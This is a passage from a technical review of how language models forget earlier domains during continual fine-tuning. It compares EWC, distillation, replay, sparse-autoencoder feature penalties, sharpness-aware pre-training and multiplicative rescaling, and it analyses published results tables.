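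The Fisher information was computed from MMLU, which was also one of the seven tests, so that test favours EWC. But English scores on the other six also held up, which suggests that a set of exam questions can stand in for missing pre-training text. The paper puts the start of saturation at a penalty strength of about $10^{11}$, but there was no run between $10^9$ and $10^{12}$, so it could start anywhere in that range. Penalty strengths this large also suggest that the Fisher values were tiny. The model learned only one new body of text, so the experiment does not show how the penalty would accumulate over several.

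### Eight tasks in a row

Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, tested EWC over a longer sequence. They trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on TRACE, a benchmark of eight varied tasks, in this order: judging the stance of Chinese posts, classifying central-bank statements, summarising meetings, completing Python code, answering science questions, solving two kinds of arithmetic problem, and simplifying German news. Each task had 5,000 training examples. They trained a single low-rank update (LoRA) and applied EWC to its 864 million parameters.

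They report the average score on each task just after the model learned it, which measures plasticity, and the share of that score that remained at the end. Any task that improved counts as 100%. Unlike FR, this share includes the last task, which the model has had no chance to forget, so an average loss of 10% over all eight tasks is a loss of about 12% over the seven earlier ones.

For λ = 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the average final score on validation data was 0.512, 0.554, 0.498 and 0.360. At the best value, 100, the model learned new tasks as well as with plain fine-tuning (0.584 against 0.564) but still lost about 10% of each task's score on average. At 10,000 it kept 99.1% of what it had learned, but its average score on newly learned tasks fell to 0.412, which is 27% below plain fine-tuning. This drop was measured in a single training run. The tested values differ by factors of ten,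 so a value such as 300 might have given a better compromise than any of the four.

The average loss of 10% was spread very unevenly across tasks. At λ = 100, the model's final scores were 0.342 on Chinese posts and 0.391 on central-bank statements, its first two tasks. Scores after every task are public for only two runs, both of which used other methods. In those runs, the model scored about 0.49 on the first task and 0.69 on the second just after learning them. If the EWC run learned them equally well, it lost about 30% of the first score and over 40% of the second, and these two tasks account for nearly all of the average loss. The EWC run lost nothing on meeting summaries, the third task.

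Wu and colleagues' translation model also forgot its oldest material most, possibly because its penalty was likewise too weak while it covered only one domain. A larger λ for the first step or two might have reduced this forgetting, but the same λ in later steps would have caused saturation.

### Why protecting weights may be too blunt

Ning and colleagues argue that no choice of λ can fully solve the problem, because a weight is the wrong thing to protect. A network represents many more concepts than it has neurons (the units inside each layer), so each neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts. The weights of a neuron that matters for Chinese posts may also matter for arithmetic. EWC gives each weight a single importance value, and protecting a weight for the first task also blocks changes that the second task needs.

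Testing this required a finer unit than the neuron. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a layer's internal state, here 3,584 numbers, as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 16,384. Researchers use features because they tend to respond to a single concept, such as a topic, more often than neurons do. The typical neuron in Gemma 2 contributed to between 500 and 1,350 of these features.

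In the first test, they took the 5% of features that mattered most for each of two tasks and trained a simple classifier to tell from a feature's direction which task it belonged to. They did the same for neurons, choosing them by Fisher information. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.87 to 0.88 with features and 0.50 with neurons, so it could not identify the task from the directions of important neurons.

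The second test measured side effects. Suppose EWC protects the neurons that matter most for task A. Their output directions span part of the layer's internal space, and any feature that lies largely within that part becomes harder to change. Ning and colleagues calculated how much of each feature lies there, first for the features task A uses and then for those task B uses. If protection were perfectly selective, the features of B would be mostly free. The table gives the exposure of B's features divided by that of A's, so 1 means no selectivity:

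| Task sequence | Protecting weights | Protecting features |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE, eight varied tasks | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Ten medical tasks | 0.96 | 0.61 |

Protecting neurons for one task constrained the features of other tasks almost as much as its own.

The two columns are not quite on the same scale. The top 5% of a layer's roughly 14,000 neurons is about 700, and 700 random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would cover about 44% of the length of any feature. The ratio for weights could therefore hardly fall much below 0.44, while the ratio for features has no such floor. Still, 0.91 and 0.96 are far above 0.44, and the diagnosis probably holds. It is less clear how much of EWC's failure the diagnosis explains, because the tests measured the neurons of the original model while EWC acted on the parameters of the low-rank update.

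That second point matters because a low-rank update is a product of two matrices, and EWC penalised changes to each separately. In the simplest case, the update is a product of two numbers, $b\times a$. The pairs (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) give the same product and so the same model, but EWC penalises moving from one to the other. This is the same problem as in the two-weight example, where the penalty blocked a harmless change.

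*Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) reports that separate penalties on the two low-rank matrices reduce plasticity, and estimates the Fisher information for the full weight matrix instead. With this change, a 1-billion-weight Llama model that learned five text-classification tasks in sequence reached an average accuracy of 63.1%, against 60.0% for O-LoRA, a method that gives each task its own low-rank update. In Ning and colleagues' experiments, O-LoRA beat EWC by a wide margin. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some of EWC's apparent limits come from how it is implemented.

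### A penalty on features

Ning and colleagues propose to leave the weights alone and penalise changes in the features. Before training on a new task, the program runs the task's text through the original model and gives each feature $i$ a score $m_i$ between 0 and 1 for how strongly the task uses it. Features whose directions resemble those of heavily used ones also get some credit. During training, the program measures the drift $d_i$, the average change in the feature's activation compared with the original model. The loss is

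$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_i(1-m_i)\max(0,\,d_i-\varepsilon_s)^2+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i\max(0,\,\varepsilon_p m_i-d_i)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of features. The first sum penalises drift in features that the task does not use, but only beyond an allowance $\varepsilon_s$. With an allowance of 0.1, a drift of 0.08 costs nothing and one of 0.3 costs 0.04 before weighting. The second sum does the opposite. It penalises features that the task does use if they move too little, so the model cannot avoid forgetting simply by refusing to learn. EWC is the special case with weights in place of features, Fisher information in place of $1-m_i$, no allowance and no second sum.

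In this form the method stores no old text and measures drift only on the new task's examples. Like distillation on new-domain text, it can therefore miss drift that appears only on examples from earlier tasks. A second version stores the model's internal states for 200 examples of each earlier task and penalises drift in every feature on those examples.

The table shows the average final score, the share of each task's score that the model retained, and the average score just after learning. All methods except O-LoRA trained one shared low-rank update. The medical sequence has ten tasks:

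| Method | Gemma 2, TRACE | Llama 3.1, TRACE | Gemma 2, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.379 / 69.3% / 0.564 | 0.556 / 91.8% / 0.607 | 0.482 / 74.5% / 0.667 |
| EWC, λ = 100 | 0.524 / 89.6% / 0.584 | 0.564 / 97.3% / 0.578 | 0.477 / 74.7% / 0.653 |
| Feature penalty, new text only | 0.539 / 93.2% / 0.580 | 0.575 / 93.0% / 0.620 | 0.501 / 80.5% / 0.635 |
| Feature penalty, stored old states | 0.559 / 97.0% / 0.570 | 0.601 / 97.9% / 0.613 | 0.620 / 92.6% / 0.662 |
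| Feature distillation, stored old states | 0.565 / 95.6% / 0.591 | 0.597 / 98.1% / 0.606 | 0.519 / 83.2% / 0.623 |
| O-LoRA | 0.627 / 96.5% / 0.648 | 0.602 / 95.6% / 0.628 | 0.509 / 86.3% / 0.576 |

The EWC row is the best illustration so far of why one penalty strength can't suit every domain. Ning and colleagues used λ = 100 in all three columns. With Gemma 2 on TRACE, this prevented two thirds of the forgetting without any saturation. With Llama 3.1, it prevented most of the forgetting but lowered the score on newly learned tasks by 5%. On the medical tasks, where they reused the value without tuning it, it prevented almost no forgetting, and the final score was slightly below that of plain fine-tuning.

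The feature penalty without old data beat EWC in all three columns, by 0.011 to 0.024. For Gemma 2, the gap is about the size of the variation between training runs, so the consistency across columns is better evidence than the result in any single column. These results do not show that the feature penalty has a better trade-off curve everywhere. With Llama 3.1, it learned more and forgot more than EWC, as EWC with a weaker penalty would also have done.

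Both parts of the penalty improved the final score on TRACE. In single runs, the score was 0.351 with neither sum, 0.480 with only the first, 0.385 with only the second, and 0.538 with both. Adding the second sum to the first raised both the scores on newly learned tasks and the share that the model retained, so making the right features move also reduced forgetting.

Storing old states helped more, which fits the earlier argument about which texts to measure on. The gain was largest on the medical tasks, where the version with stored states beat feature distillation by 0.101, but about 0.086 of that came from two of the ten tasks. On one of those two, checking public-health claims, the version with stored states scored 0.862, while every other method scored between 0.18 and 0.28.

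O-LoRA had the highest final score on TRACE with both models. It also learned new tasks best there, presumably because each task got a fresh update instead of one that earlier tasks had already shaped. Its storage grows with every task, and it did poorly on the medical sequence.

Feature penalties require a sparse autoencoder for the model being trained. The public ones for Llama 3.1 reproduced only about 57% of the variation in the model's internal states, so Ning and colleagues had to train their own. Once a good autoencoder is available, the penalties add modest overhead. Each training step took 11% longer than plain fine-tuning, compared with 6% longer for EWC, and the feature dictionary takes up about 0.7 gigabytes, compared with 6.5 for the old parameter values and Fisher information that EWC stores.

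### Comparisons at a single setting

Many papers on large language models include EWC and distillation only as baselines for a new method, and run each at one fixed setting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the widest such comparison in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*. They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion weights on the eight TRACE tasks, with 1,000 examples per task and three task orders. They set λ = 0.5 for EWC. For Learning without Forgetting, the distillation method of Li and Hoiem, they used a temperature of 2 and a coefficient of 0.5, which is a distillation weight of about a third in the notation used earlier.

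The table gives the average score just after learning each task and then the average score at the end, over the three orders. The first number follows from the published final score and backward transfer:

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Distillation | Plain low-rank update | Singular-vector selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 44.2 → 29.7 | 42.9 → 34.7 | 38.2 → 29.0 | 45.2 → 40.8 | 50.5 → 49.8 |
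| Mistral (7B) | 34.3 → 17.3 | 34.3 → 18.4 | 26.9 → 12.0 | 50.2 → 44.2 | 48.3 → 47.3 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 43.3 → 34.3 | 44.0 → 38.1 | 35.7 → 26.2 | 55.9 → 51.2 | 54.3 → 53.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 53.1 → 48.3 | 51.5 → 47.8 | 44.1 → 36.1 | 52.6 → 47.8 | 57.1 → 57.2 |

EWC learned new tasks about as well as plain fine-tuning but still forgot a lot, as one would expect from a weak penalty. Distillation learned new tasks 6 to 9 points worse than plain fine-tuning on every model, and its final score was also lower.

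But each of these results is one point on a method's trade-off curve. With a larger λ, EWC might have retained much more of the earlier domains with little loss in learning new ones. Ning and colleagues chose λ = 100 after a search, although their Fisher values may have been on a different scale. A smaller distillation weight might have removed the saturation. At a weight of a third, the mixed target always gives the correct word the highest probability, so a shortfall of 6 to 9 points is surprising. Training lasted only about 80 updates per task, and distillation may have slowed learning, in which case longer training would have helped more than a different weight.

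The baselines were also handicapped because plain fine-tuning, EWC and distillation updated all the weights with a learning rate a tenth of that for the low-rank methods. On Mistral and Gemma 2, plain fine-tuning scored 13 to 16 points lower on newly learned tasks than a plain low-rank update. EWC and distillation had the same disadvantage, so the table cannot show how well either would work with a low-rank update, which is how most teams would use them on models of this size.

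A search over λ is feasible at least on small models. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports EWC experiments that search over λ for each version of a 60-million-weight model learning to predict program code, and compares the resulting trade-off curves.

Wang and colleagues also measured general abilities outside the sequence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 averaged 3% after plain fine-tuning, 4% with EWC, 3% with distillation and 34% with a plain low-rank update. The EWC penalty protects the tasks in the sequence, but without pre-training data to compute a Fisher estimate, presumably nothing protected the original model while it learned the first task. Šliogeris and colleagues avoided this problem by using MMLU questions in place of the pre-training data, and their model kept its mathematical ability.

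Wang and colleagues' method also uses a substitute for the missing text. Any weight matrix is a sum of components. Each component picks out one direction in the layer's input, scales it by a number called the singular value, and writes the result in one output direction. The method trains all the singular values but changes the directions of only some components.

To choose components, the program gives each one two scores. The benefit is how steeply the new task's loss falls when the component's directions turn. The disturbance is how much the same change would alter the layer's output on old text, $\mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta W x\rVert^2$, where $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights and $x$ is an input to the layer. The program estimates the disturbance on 30,000 general texts, two thirds of them web pages and the rest Python code. It first discards components with very high disturbance, then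 those for which another component has at least as much benefit and no more disturbance, and finally those whose benefit is small relative to their disturbance.

With this method, the models forgot almost nothing. Compared with a plain low-rank update, two models scored higher on newly learned tasks and the other two scored slightly lower. Llama 3 kept 50% on GSM8K.

A further experiment on Llama 3 suggests that the cost score matters more than the benefit score. Wang and colleagues trained the same number of components but chose those with either the highest or the lowest cost scores. With the highest, accuracy on GSM8K was 2.7% and the average score on newly learned tasks was 36.6. With the lowest, accuracy was 51.4% and the average score was 51.3. Avoiding damage to old abilities therefore improved learning as well, probably because later tasks depend on those abilities. Choosing components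 by low cost score alone gave a final score of 51.1, compared with 49.6 for the full method. When cost scores were equal, choosing components with high benefit scores raised the scores on newly learned tasks by only about 0.7 points.

Distillation did better in *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026), where a model learned a sequence of tasks with one shared low-rank update. Distillation raised its final accuracy from 0.584 to about 0.71. Choosing the best earlier model as teacher for each batch gained nothing over choosing one at random. Performance collapsed when the experimenters removed the part of the teacher's signal that it shared with the original model. In that setting, distillation worked by keeping the student close to the original model, and hardly at all by passing on what a particular teacher had learned.

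The text on which the student is compared with the teacher also seems to matter for large models. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with several kinds of distillation on facts presented in sequence. In its main comparison, on-policy distillation, where the student trains on its own answers, improved retention.

### Where in the model the forgetting is

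In one of the runs that Ning and colleagues published in detail, Gemma 2 with plain fine-tuning scored 0.658 on meeting summaries just after learning them. Three tasks later it scored 0.065, and after the next arithmetic task 0.000. Then it learned to simplify German news, and its score on meeting summaries rose to 0.482, although its training had included no meetings since the third task. The model had evidently kept the ability to summarise. Presumably the arithmetic tasks had taught it to answer everything with a number, and the German task got it writing prose again.

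A score of zero can therefore mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it no longer uses it. Kim and colleagues separated the two by measuring forgetting at three places in the same model:

1. At the output layer, as training left it. This is the ordinary test score.
2. With a probe, a new simple classifier that they trained on the frozen model's internal states. It shows what information someone could still extract.
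3. In the internal states themselves, without any classifier. They grouped the states into clusters and checked how well the clusters matched the correct classes.

The experiments trained models on sequences of 5 to 15 tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions by topic. When text-generating models were plainly fine-tuned, forgetting averaged 86.7 points at the output layer, but the probe found almost none in most cases. The internal states showed an intermediate amount of forgetting, with old classes less well separated than before but far from mixed up.

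They then asked whether models that forget less also learn less. For each place, they correlated backward transfer with the gain from training on each new task. A negative correlation means that more retention goes with less learning:

| Place of measurement | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.43 |
| Probe | −0.19 | −0.62 to 0.65 |
| Internal states | −0.74 | −0.93 to −0.43 |

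The correlation was positive for some models and negative for others at the output layer and with the probe. In the internal states, it was negative in all 150 combinations of ten models, five clustering methods and three scores. A check without clusters gave a correlation of −0.87. The trade-off that earlier sections derived for simple models therefore seems to exist inside language models, even when it doesn't appear in test scores.

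The correlation of −0.74 somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence. The score just after learning a task is subtracted in backward transfer and added in the gain, so chance variation in that score alone pushes the correlation below zero. The same effect is present at the other two places, where the correlation was weak, so it cannot fully explain the −0.74. The 150 combinations also share the same ten models, so they amount to far fewer than 150 independent tests.

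To find out how much of the apparent forgetting is only a fault of the output layer, Kim and colleagues froze the rest of each model and retrained that layer alone. A model trained on all tasks together averaged 96.4% accuracy. The table shows how close the sequentially trained models came:

| Method | Accuracy after the sequence | After retraining the output layer | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
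| Plain fine-tuning | 11.1% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| L2KD (distillation) | 40.7% | 95.6% | 98.5% |
| LAMOL_KD (distillation) | 40.6% | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| PCLL (replay) | 41.6% | 94.5% | 96.6% |

With distillation and replay, nearly all of the remaining forgetting was in the output layer. Plain fine-tuning also damaged the rest of the model. The forgetting that retraining could not reverse was close to zero on one set of tasks and about 44 points on another.

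These recoveries are a best case, because the model was retrained on each task's training data before being tested on that task, which a team without the old data could not do. A version that used only about one stored example per class raised the final accuracy of a 1-billion-weight model by 23.8 points on average.

A claim that a method prevents forgetting is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where in the model forgetting was measured. Users see only the output, so for them a broken output layer is forgetting. But if the internal states are intact, a small correction to the output layer may be enough, as Wu, Chen and colleagues found for image classes. A stronger penalty on all the weights would then cause saturation to protect information the model never lost. Kim and colleagues did not test EWC, so it is unknown how much of its benefit in large language models comes from the output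 layer.

All their tasks were sentence classification, and each used labels that no other task used. A model that had just learned one set of labels tended to answer every question with one of those labels, which makes the output layer seem especially prone to forgetting. Legal and medical texts share most of their words, so the output layer probably accounts for less of the forgetting between domains. The meeting summaries show that something similar can happen when a model writes longer text, but nobody seems to have measured how often.

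Measuring only a model's output can also miss saturation. On the bank customers' questions, Kim and colleagues compared a low-rank update with full fine-tuning of a 1-billion-weight Llama model. Both lost more than 82 points at the output, so they were equally bad by the usual measure. In its internal states, the model with the low-rank update forgot about half as much as the fully fine-tuned one (1.9 points against 3.7) but also learned less than half as much (2.7 against 6.1). In larger models trained the same way, the internal states retained old classes better, but the gain on new ones improved less consistently.

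## What reduces forgetting and saturation together

Raising EWC's λ or the distillation weight reduces forgetting but increases saturation, moving the model along its method's trade-off curve. Reducing both requires a change that shifts the whole curve, so that a model with the same score on the new domain performs better on the old ones. Showing such a shift means comparing the changed method with EWC at several strengths.

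Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, made such a comparison with GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million weights. It learned eight domains in turn, among them medical abstracts, encyclopedia articles and fiction, from 200,000 tokens each. Every run in the table trained a single low-rank update across the whole sequence. The figures are average changes in perplexity from the original model, so negative numbers are improvements:

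| Training | Each domain, just after learning it | Earlier domains, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | −24.3% | +11.7% |
| EWC, λ = 1,000 | −24.1% | +3.3% |
| EWC, λ = 10,000 | −21.5% | −5.3% |
| EWC, λ = 100,000 | −14.7% | −11.7% |
| Replay | −22.4% | −13.7% |

In the EWC rows, going from the weakest to the strongest penalty improved the result on earlier domains by 15 points but made learning of new domains worse by 9. Replay gave a much better trade-off. It learned new domains better than EWC at λ = 10,000 and ended with better results on the old ones than EWC at λ = 100,000.

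Both columns measure change from the original model, so a model can have a negative number in the last column and still have forgotten some of what it learned. With replay, perplexity on a domain was 22.4% lower just after training and 13.7% lower at the end, so the model lost more than a third of its gain.

### Mixing in old text

Yao and colleagues kept 16 sequences of about 1,000 tokens from each domain and used them in every fourth training step. After eight domains the buffer held 128 sequences, about one megabyte. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of why so little text has such a large effect.

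They analysed a Transformer with one layer that learns facts such as a person's university. In this model, each token $s$ of the input has a score for each possible answer $o$, which sets how strongly the token supports that answer. Training moves the scores towards values that reproduce how often each answer goes with each token in the training text. If the text contains only new facts, the old scores eventually disappear, wherever they started. If a share α of the text is new and the rest is old, the frequencies that training aims for become

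$$\Pr(o\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\Pr_{\text{old}}(o\mid s)+\alpha\Pr_{\text{new}}(o\mid s)$$

and the old answers are part of the target. From this, Wang and colleagues conclude that replay changes where training ends up, while a penalty on the weights changes only how fast it gets there.

The second half of that conclusion is too general. In the one-weight example with λ = 1, the weight stops at 0.5 however long training lasts, so the penalty does change the end point. Wang and colleagues' own equation also contains a term through which the penalty shifts the end point. They argue that this term preserves what the model knows about a token only if every one of that token's scores has substantial importance, which they think will not happen in a model that stores many facts. Their claim therefore assumes that some weights will have importance estimates so low that they get almost no protection, and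 that training on new facts will overwrite the old ones through those weights.

In their experiment, a model learned invented biographies of 100,000 people, then those of 20,000 others. Each person had five attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The table gives results for a model with 0.5 billion weights, in per cent. A first token is correct if the model's answer starts correctly, and an exact match requires the whole answer:

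| Training on the new people | Old people, first token | New people, first token | New people, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.2 | 95.4 | 65.2 |
| EWC, strength $10^6$ | 23.2 | 95.2 | 39.7 |
| EWC, strength $10^7$ | 12.6 | 93.4 | 18.6 |
| EWC, strength $10^8$ | 13.2 | 95.2 | 10.0 |
| Replay, 10% real old text | 94.2 | 95.5 | 84.2 |
| Replay, 10% text generated by the old model | 64.7 | 95.5 | 75.3 |

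Before the second stage, the model got 95% of first tokens right for the old people. EWC preserved none of the old facts and made the model learn the complete new answers much less well. Replaying real text preserved nearly all the old facts and improved the exact-match score on the new people.

The experiment is a hard test for a penalty. Training stopped only after the model had more than 90% of the new first tokens right, so every run ended with the new domain almost fully learned, and slower forgetting brought no benefit if learning slowed too. The very large penalty strengths also suggest tiny Fisher values, as Liu and Chang would predict for text that a model has memorised. But EWC worked quite well for Yao and colleagues, who trained briefly on general prose, which does not require the model to memorise thousands of facts. If a penalty mostly slows forgetting, that can be enough in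 a short run.

Replay also seems to protect old facts that are missing from the buffer. In another run, Wang and colleagues stored two biographies for half of the old people and none for the other half. First-token accuracy over all the old people was about 83%. If the stored half scored 95%, the other half would have scored about 70%, compared with 25% without replay. Storing one biography per person still did better for a similar amount of text, so a buffer should cover many different examples.

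A small share of old text in the training mix can be enough. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, trained models of the Llama family on 100 billion tokens in each of several languages, and found that replay made learning stable and prevented forgetting. Replaying a few old examples was a better use of computation than a larger model, but only up to a low replay rate. Gradient alignment, which favours updates that lower the loss on old and new examples together, had a similar effect, and their version added almost no computation or memory.

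If the old text is gone, the old model can generate a substitute, as Resta and Bacciu's translation model did. Wang and colleagues find the snippets of the new text to which the old model pays most attention, on the theory that those tokens carry the most knowledge. They use these snippets as prompts, which the old model continues with related facts of its own. An older method, prompting with a special start token, worked nearly as well in a model with 0.5 billion weights (62.6% against 64.7% on the people learned earlier). In a model with 160 million weights, the new prompts did far better when generated text made up half the training mix (55.9% against 21.0%), but they scored only 22.0% when it made up 10%.

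Wang and colleagues also trained two models, of 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, on a billion tokens of legal text. After plain training, the smaller one scored 24.4% on law exam questions and 22.5% on other subjects, no better than guessing among the four options. With generated replay, it scored 30.9% and 40.2%. Replay evidently preserved the model's ability to answer exam questions, but the experiment gives little evidence of how much law it learned.

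Gu and colleagues found that adding EWC to replay lowered scores on both new and old languages. The one-weight example explains the lower scores on new languages. With the old and new text mixed equally, training ends at the best compromise, 0.5. Adding an EWC penalty with λ = 1 counts the old domain a second time and pulls the weight back to a third. A weaker penalty could still help if the stored sample is too small to represent the old domain, but the λ that was right without replay will be too large with it.

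### Starting from a flatter minimum

Forgetting also depends on the model before adaptation starts. In the quadratic approximation behind EWC, a given movement of the weights raises the old loss in proportion to the curvature of that loss. At a flat minimum the curvature is low, so the weights can move some distance before the old loss rises much.

The one-weight example shows why flatness helps EWC. With an old loss of $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, a new loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and λ = 1, training ends at $\theta=1/(1+h)$. When the curvature $h$ is 1, the excess loss is 0.125 on both domains. When $h=0.25$, the weight ends at 0.8, and the excess loss is 0.08 on the old domain and 0.02 on the new one. Both fall because the same movement raises the old loss less, so the penalty allows the weight to move further.

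*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tests several ways of reaching flatter minima, mainly sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weights where the loss stays low when they change slightly. SAM takes about twice the computation of ordinary training because each step needs two gradients.

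When a 60-million-weight model pre-trained on 192 billion tokens was fine-tuned on program code, its loss on general text rose by 0.1 with SAM pre-training and by 0.5 with standard pre-training, at the same loss on the code. Before fine-tuning, models pre-trained with SAM generally had similar or slightly worse loss on general text than standard models. SAM's advantage after fine-tuning grew with the length of pre-training, because standard models became more prone to forgetting as they trained on more text.

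EWC also worked better from the flatter starting point. The best λ was 10,000 for both kinds of model, and SAM with EWC had the better trade-off curve on both code and music text. The two methods complement each other because SAM makes the loss less steep, and EWC limits weight changes in the directions that are still steep.

Flat minima also help a quadratic penalty by making the quadratic formula more accurate. The predicted rise in the old loss, computed from the curvature and the actual change in the weights, was closer to the measured rise for SAM models than for standard ones. In most runs the formula overestimated the rise, unlike in the earlier one-weight example with a confident prediction, where it gave an underestimate. Overestimating the rise would make a penalty restrict fairly harmless weight changes, and so cause saturation.

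Methods that need less computation had some of the same effect. Raising the peak learning rate in pre-training improved the trade-off curve with each increase, up to ten times the rate that was best for the base model. Shortening the final phase of training, in which the learning rate falls, also improved the curve. A phase lasting 5% of training was best for later adaptation, compared with 20% for the base model itself. Applying SAM only in the final 10% of training kept much of its benefit and added about 10% to the computation.

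A larger experiment continued pre-training a 1-billion-weight model for 50 billion tokens, with or without SAM. After fine-tuning on two mathematics collections, the SAM model lost 31% and 22% less on general benchmarks than the model trained without SAM. After fine-tuning on instruction-following data, it lost 35% less. The paper's conclusion reports no improvement on music text, and the reason is unclear.

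The extra work falls to whoever trains the base model. A team adapting someone else's model could run the short SAM phase itself, but it would need billions of tokens of general text, and it could also replay some of that text. All the fine-tuning in these experiments had a single stage, so it is still unclear whether the flatness lasts through several domains trained with an ordinary optimiser.

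### Restricting the update

Another way to limit damage is to allow only certain kinds of change. F-MALLOC reserves units for each domain, and low-rank updates limit how many independent directions a weight matrix can change in. These restrictions can themselves cause saturation. Carrión and Casacuberta compared low-rank updates with full fine-tuning on an English–Spanish translation model with 10 million weights. Averaged over four domains, full fine-tuning improved the model's score by 18.8%, a rank-64 update by 12.2% and a rank-1 update by 3.0%. The rank-64 update has 11% as many parameters as the model and achieved 65% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

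Carrión and Casacuberta's importance-weighted penalty on the low-rank matrices did not make up for this, since it only moved the model along the curve. They also tried to add French to a model that translated only into Spanish, and no method learned French while keeping most of the Spanish. Spanish collapsed almost at once with no penalty or with an equal penalty on all parameters, and declined gradually with the weighted penalty. They suspect that the low-rank matrices had too few parameters to hold both languages, in which case no penalty strength could have helped.

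Yao and colleagues propose a different restriction, called GAIN, that only rescales what is already in the model. A larger version, GAIN-FFN, multiplies each feed-forward hidden unit and each input to the last step of attention by a trainable number that starts at 1. GPT-2 Large then has 230,400 trainable numbers, compared with 737,000 for the low-rank update in the table above. Multiplying these numbers into the existing weights after training keeps the model the same size.

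They explain the benefit with a small theorem. The columns of a layer's output matrix are the directions in which the layer can change the model's internal state. A low-rank update can add new directions, but rescaling the columns cannot. This is unlikely to explain the benefit in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, where the output matrix has 5,120 columns in a space of 1,280 dimensions. The columns almost certainly span the whole space already, so a low-rank update has no new direction to add.

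After eight domains, the ten strongest directions of the weight matrices overlapped with the original ones by 0.91 under GAIN-FFN and by 0.53 under a low-rank update, where 1 means no change. Independently of the theorem, this supports the weaker idea that rescaling leaves the dominant structure of the matrices mostly intact.

On the same eight domains as the EWC runs, GAIN-FFN lowered perplexity by 17.3% just after learning each domain and by 13.4% on earlier domains at the end. It matched replay on the earlier domains without storing text, but replay with a low-rank update learned new domains clearly better, lowering perplexity by 22.4%. Yao and colleagues' conclusion that GAIN-FFN matches replay therefore holds only for the earlier domains. Adding replay to GAIN-FFN increased the perplexity reduction on earlier domains to 15.1% but decreased the reduction just after learning to 16.1%.

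Against EWC the result depends on how much learning a team wants. GAIN-FFN was better on both counts only than the strongest penalty. On a straight line between the two stronger EWC settings, a model that learned as much as GAIN-FFN would end about 9% better than the original on earlier domains, so GAIN-FFN's 13.4% is probably beyond the EWC curve there. A higher learning rate makes GAIN-FFN learn more and retain less:

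| Learning rate of GAIN-FFN | Each domain, just after learning it | Earlier domains, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −17.9% | −12.9% |
| 0.002 | −20.7% | −10.1% |
| 0.003 | −21.9% | −6.7% |
| 0.01 | −22.5% | +13.5% |

These runs differ slightly from the earlier ones, as the first row shows. At a rate of 0.003, GAIN-FFN is almost level with EWC at λ = 10,000 (−21.5% and −5.3%). Its curve therefore seems to lie beyond EWC's when adaptation is cautious and to meet it when learning is more thorough. At 0.01, some multipliers turned negative, which reverses the effect of units that later layers depend on, and the method failed.

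Yao and colleagues also trained a rank-1 update at a low learning rate until it had learned about as much as GAIN-FFN (17.6%). The updated model's perplexity on earlier domains was 7.2% worse than the original model's, so GAIN-FFN's lower forgetting isn't just a result of learning less.

Part of the benefit comes from changes that help across domains, rather than from protecting earlier ones. Yao and colleagues trained GAIN-FFN separately on five domains and found that between 20% and 40% of the variation in the multipliers was common to all five. When they kept only this common part, 81% of the improvement on other domains remained. The common part appears to correct a weighting of units in the original model that is wrong for most text, so training on any domain helps the others. Domains with less in common might benefit less.

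The results on larger models are harder to interpret. On Mistral, which has 7 billion weights, earlier domains ended 7.0% better than the original model with GAIN-FFN and 28.0% worse with a low-rank update. But the learning rate of 0.001 was evidently too high for the low-rank update, so the gap between the methods is probably exaggerated. In a separate test with medical abstracts, that rate made the model 5.4% worse on those abstracts, while a rate of 0.0003 made it 3.7% better. GAIN-FFN also learned only half as much on Mistral (7.0% against 14.0%), which is a good deal of saturation.

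Rescaling can only strengthen or weaken what the model has already learned. Rescaling still improved the English-only GPT-2 Large on German text by 7.4%, three points less than a low-rank update did. These experiments did not test whether a rescaled model can learn thousands of new facts, which is where I would expect the limit to show first.

### Rewriting the new domain

The methods so far change the training mix, the starting point or the update. *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how the new examples are presented. Its method, Skill Schema Transport (SST), connects each new problem to a procedure the model already uses, on the theory that training then has less to overwrite. SST adds to the question and leaves the answers unchanged, whereas *MixSD*, which has a similar aim, rewrites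 the answers.

For each training problem, the model from the previous stage reads the worked solution and writes a short description of the procedure that covers its goal, steps and typical mistakes but avoids the domain's vocabulary. The program then searches a library of earlier descriptions and adds a close match to the prompt if it finds one, and otherwise adds the new description. For the equation $u/2+3=7$, the prompt would include a general recipe to rewrite the relation, isolate the variable, solve and check. The model trains only on producing the correct answer. At test time, the prompt contains only the problem. The library stores general descriptions instead of old training examples, and it starts with a set of skills that the developers wrote.

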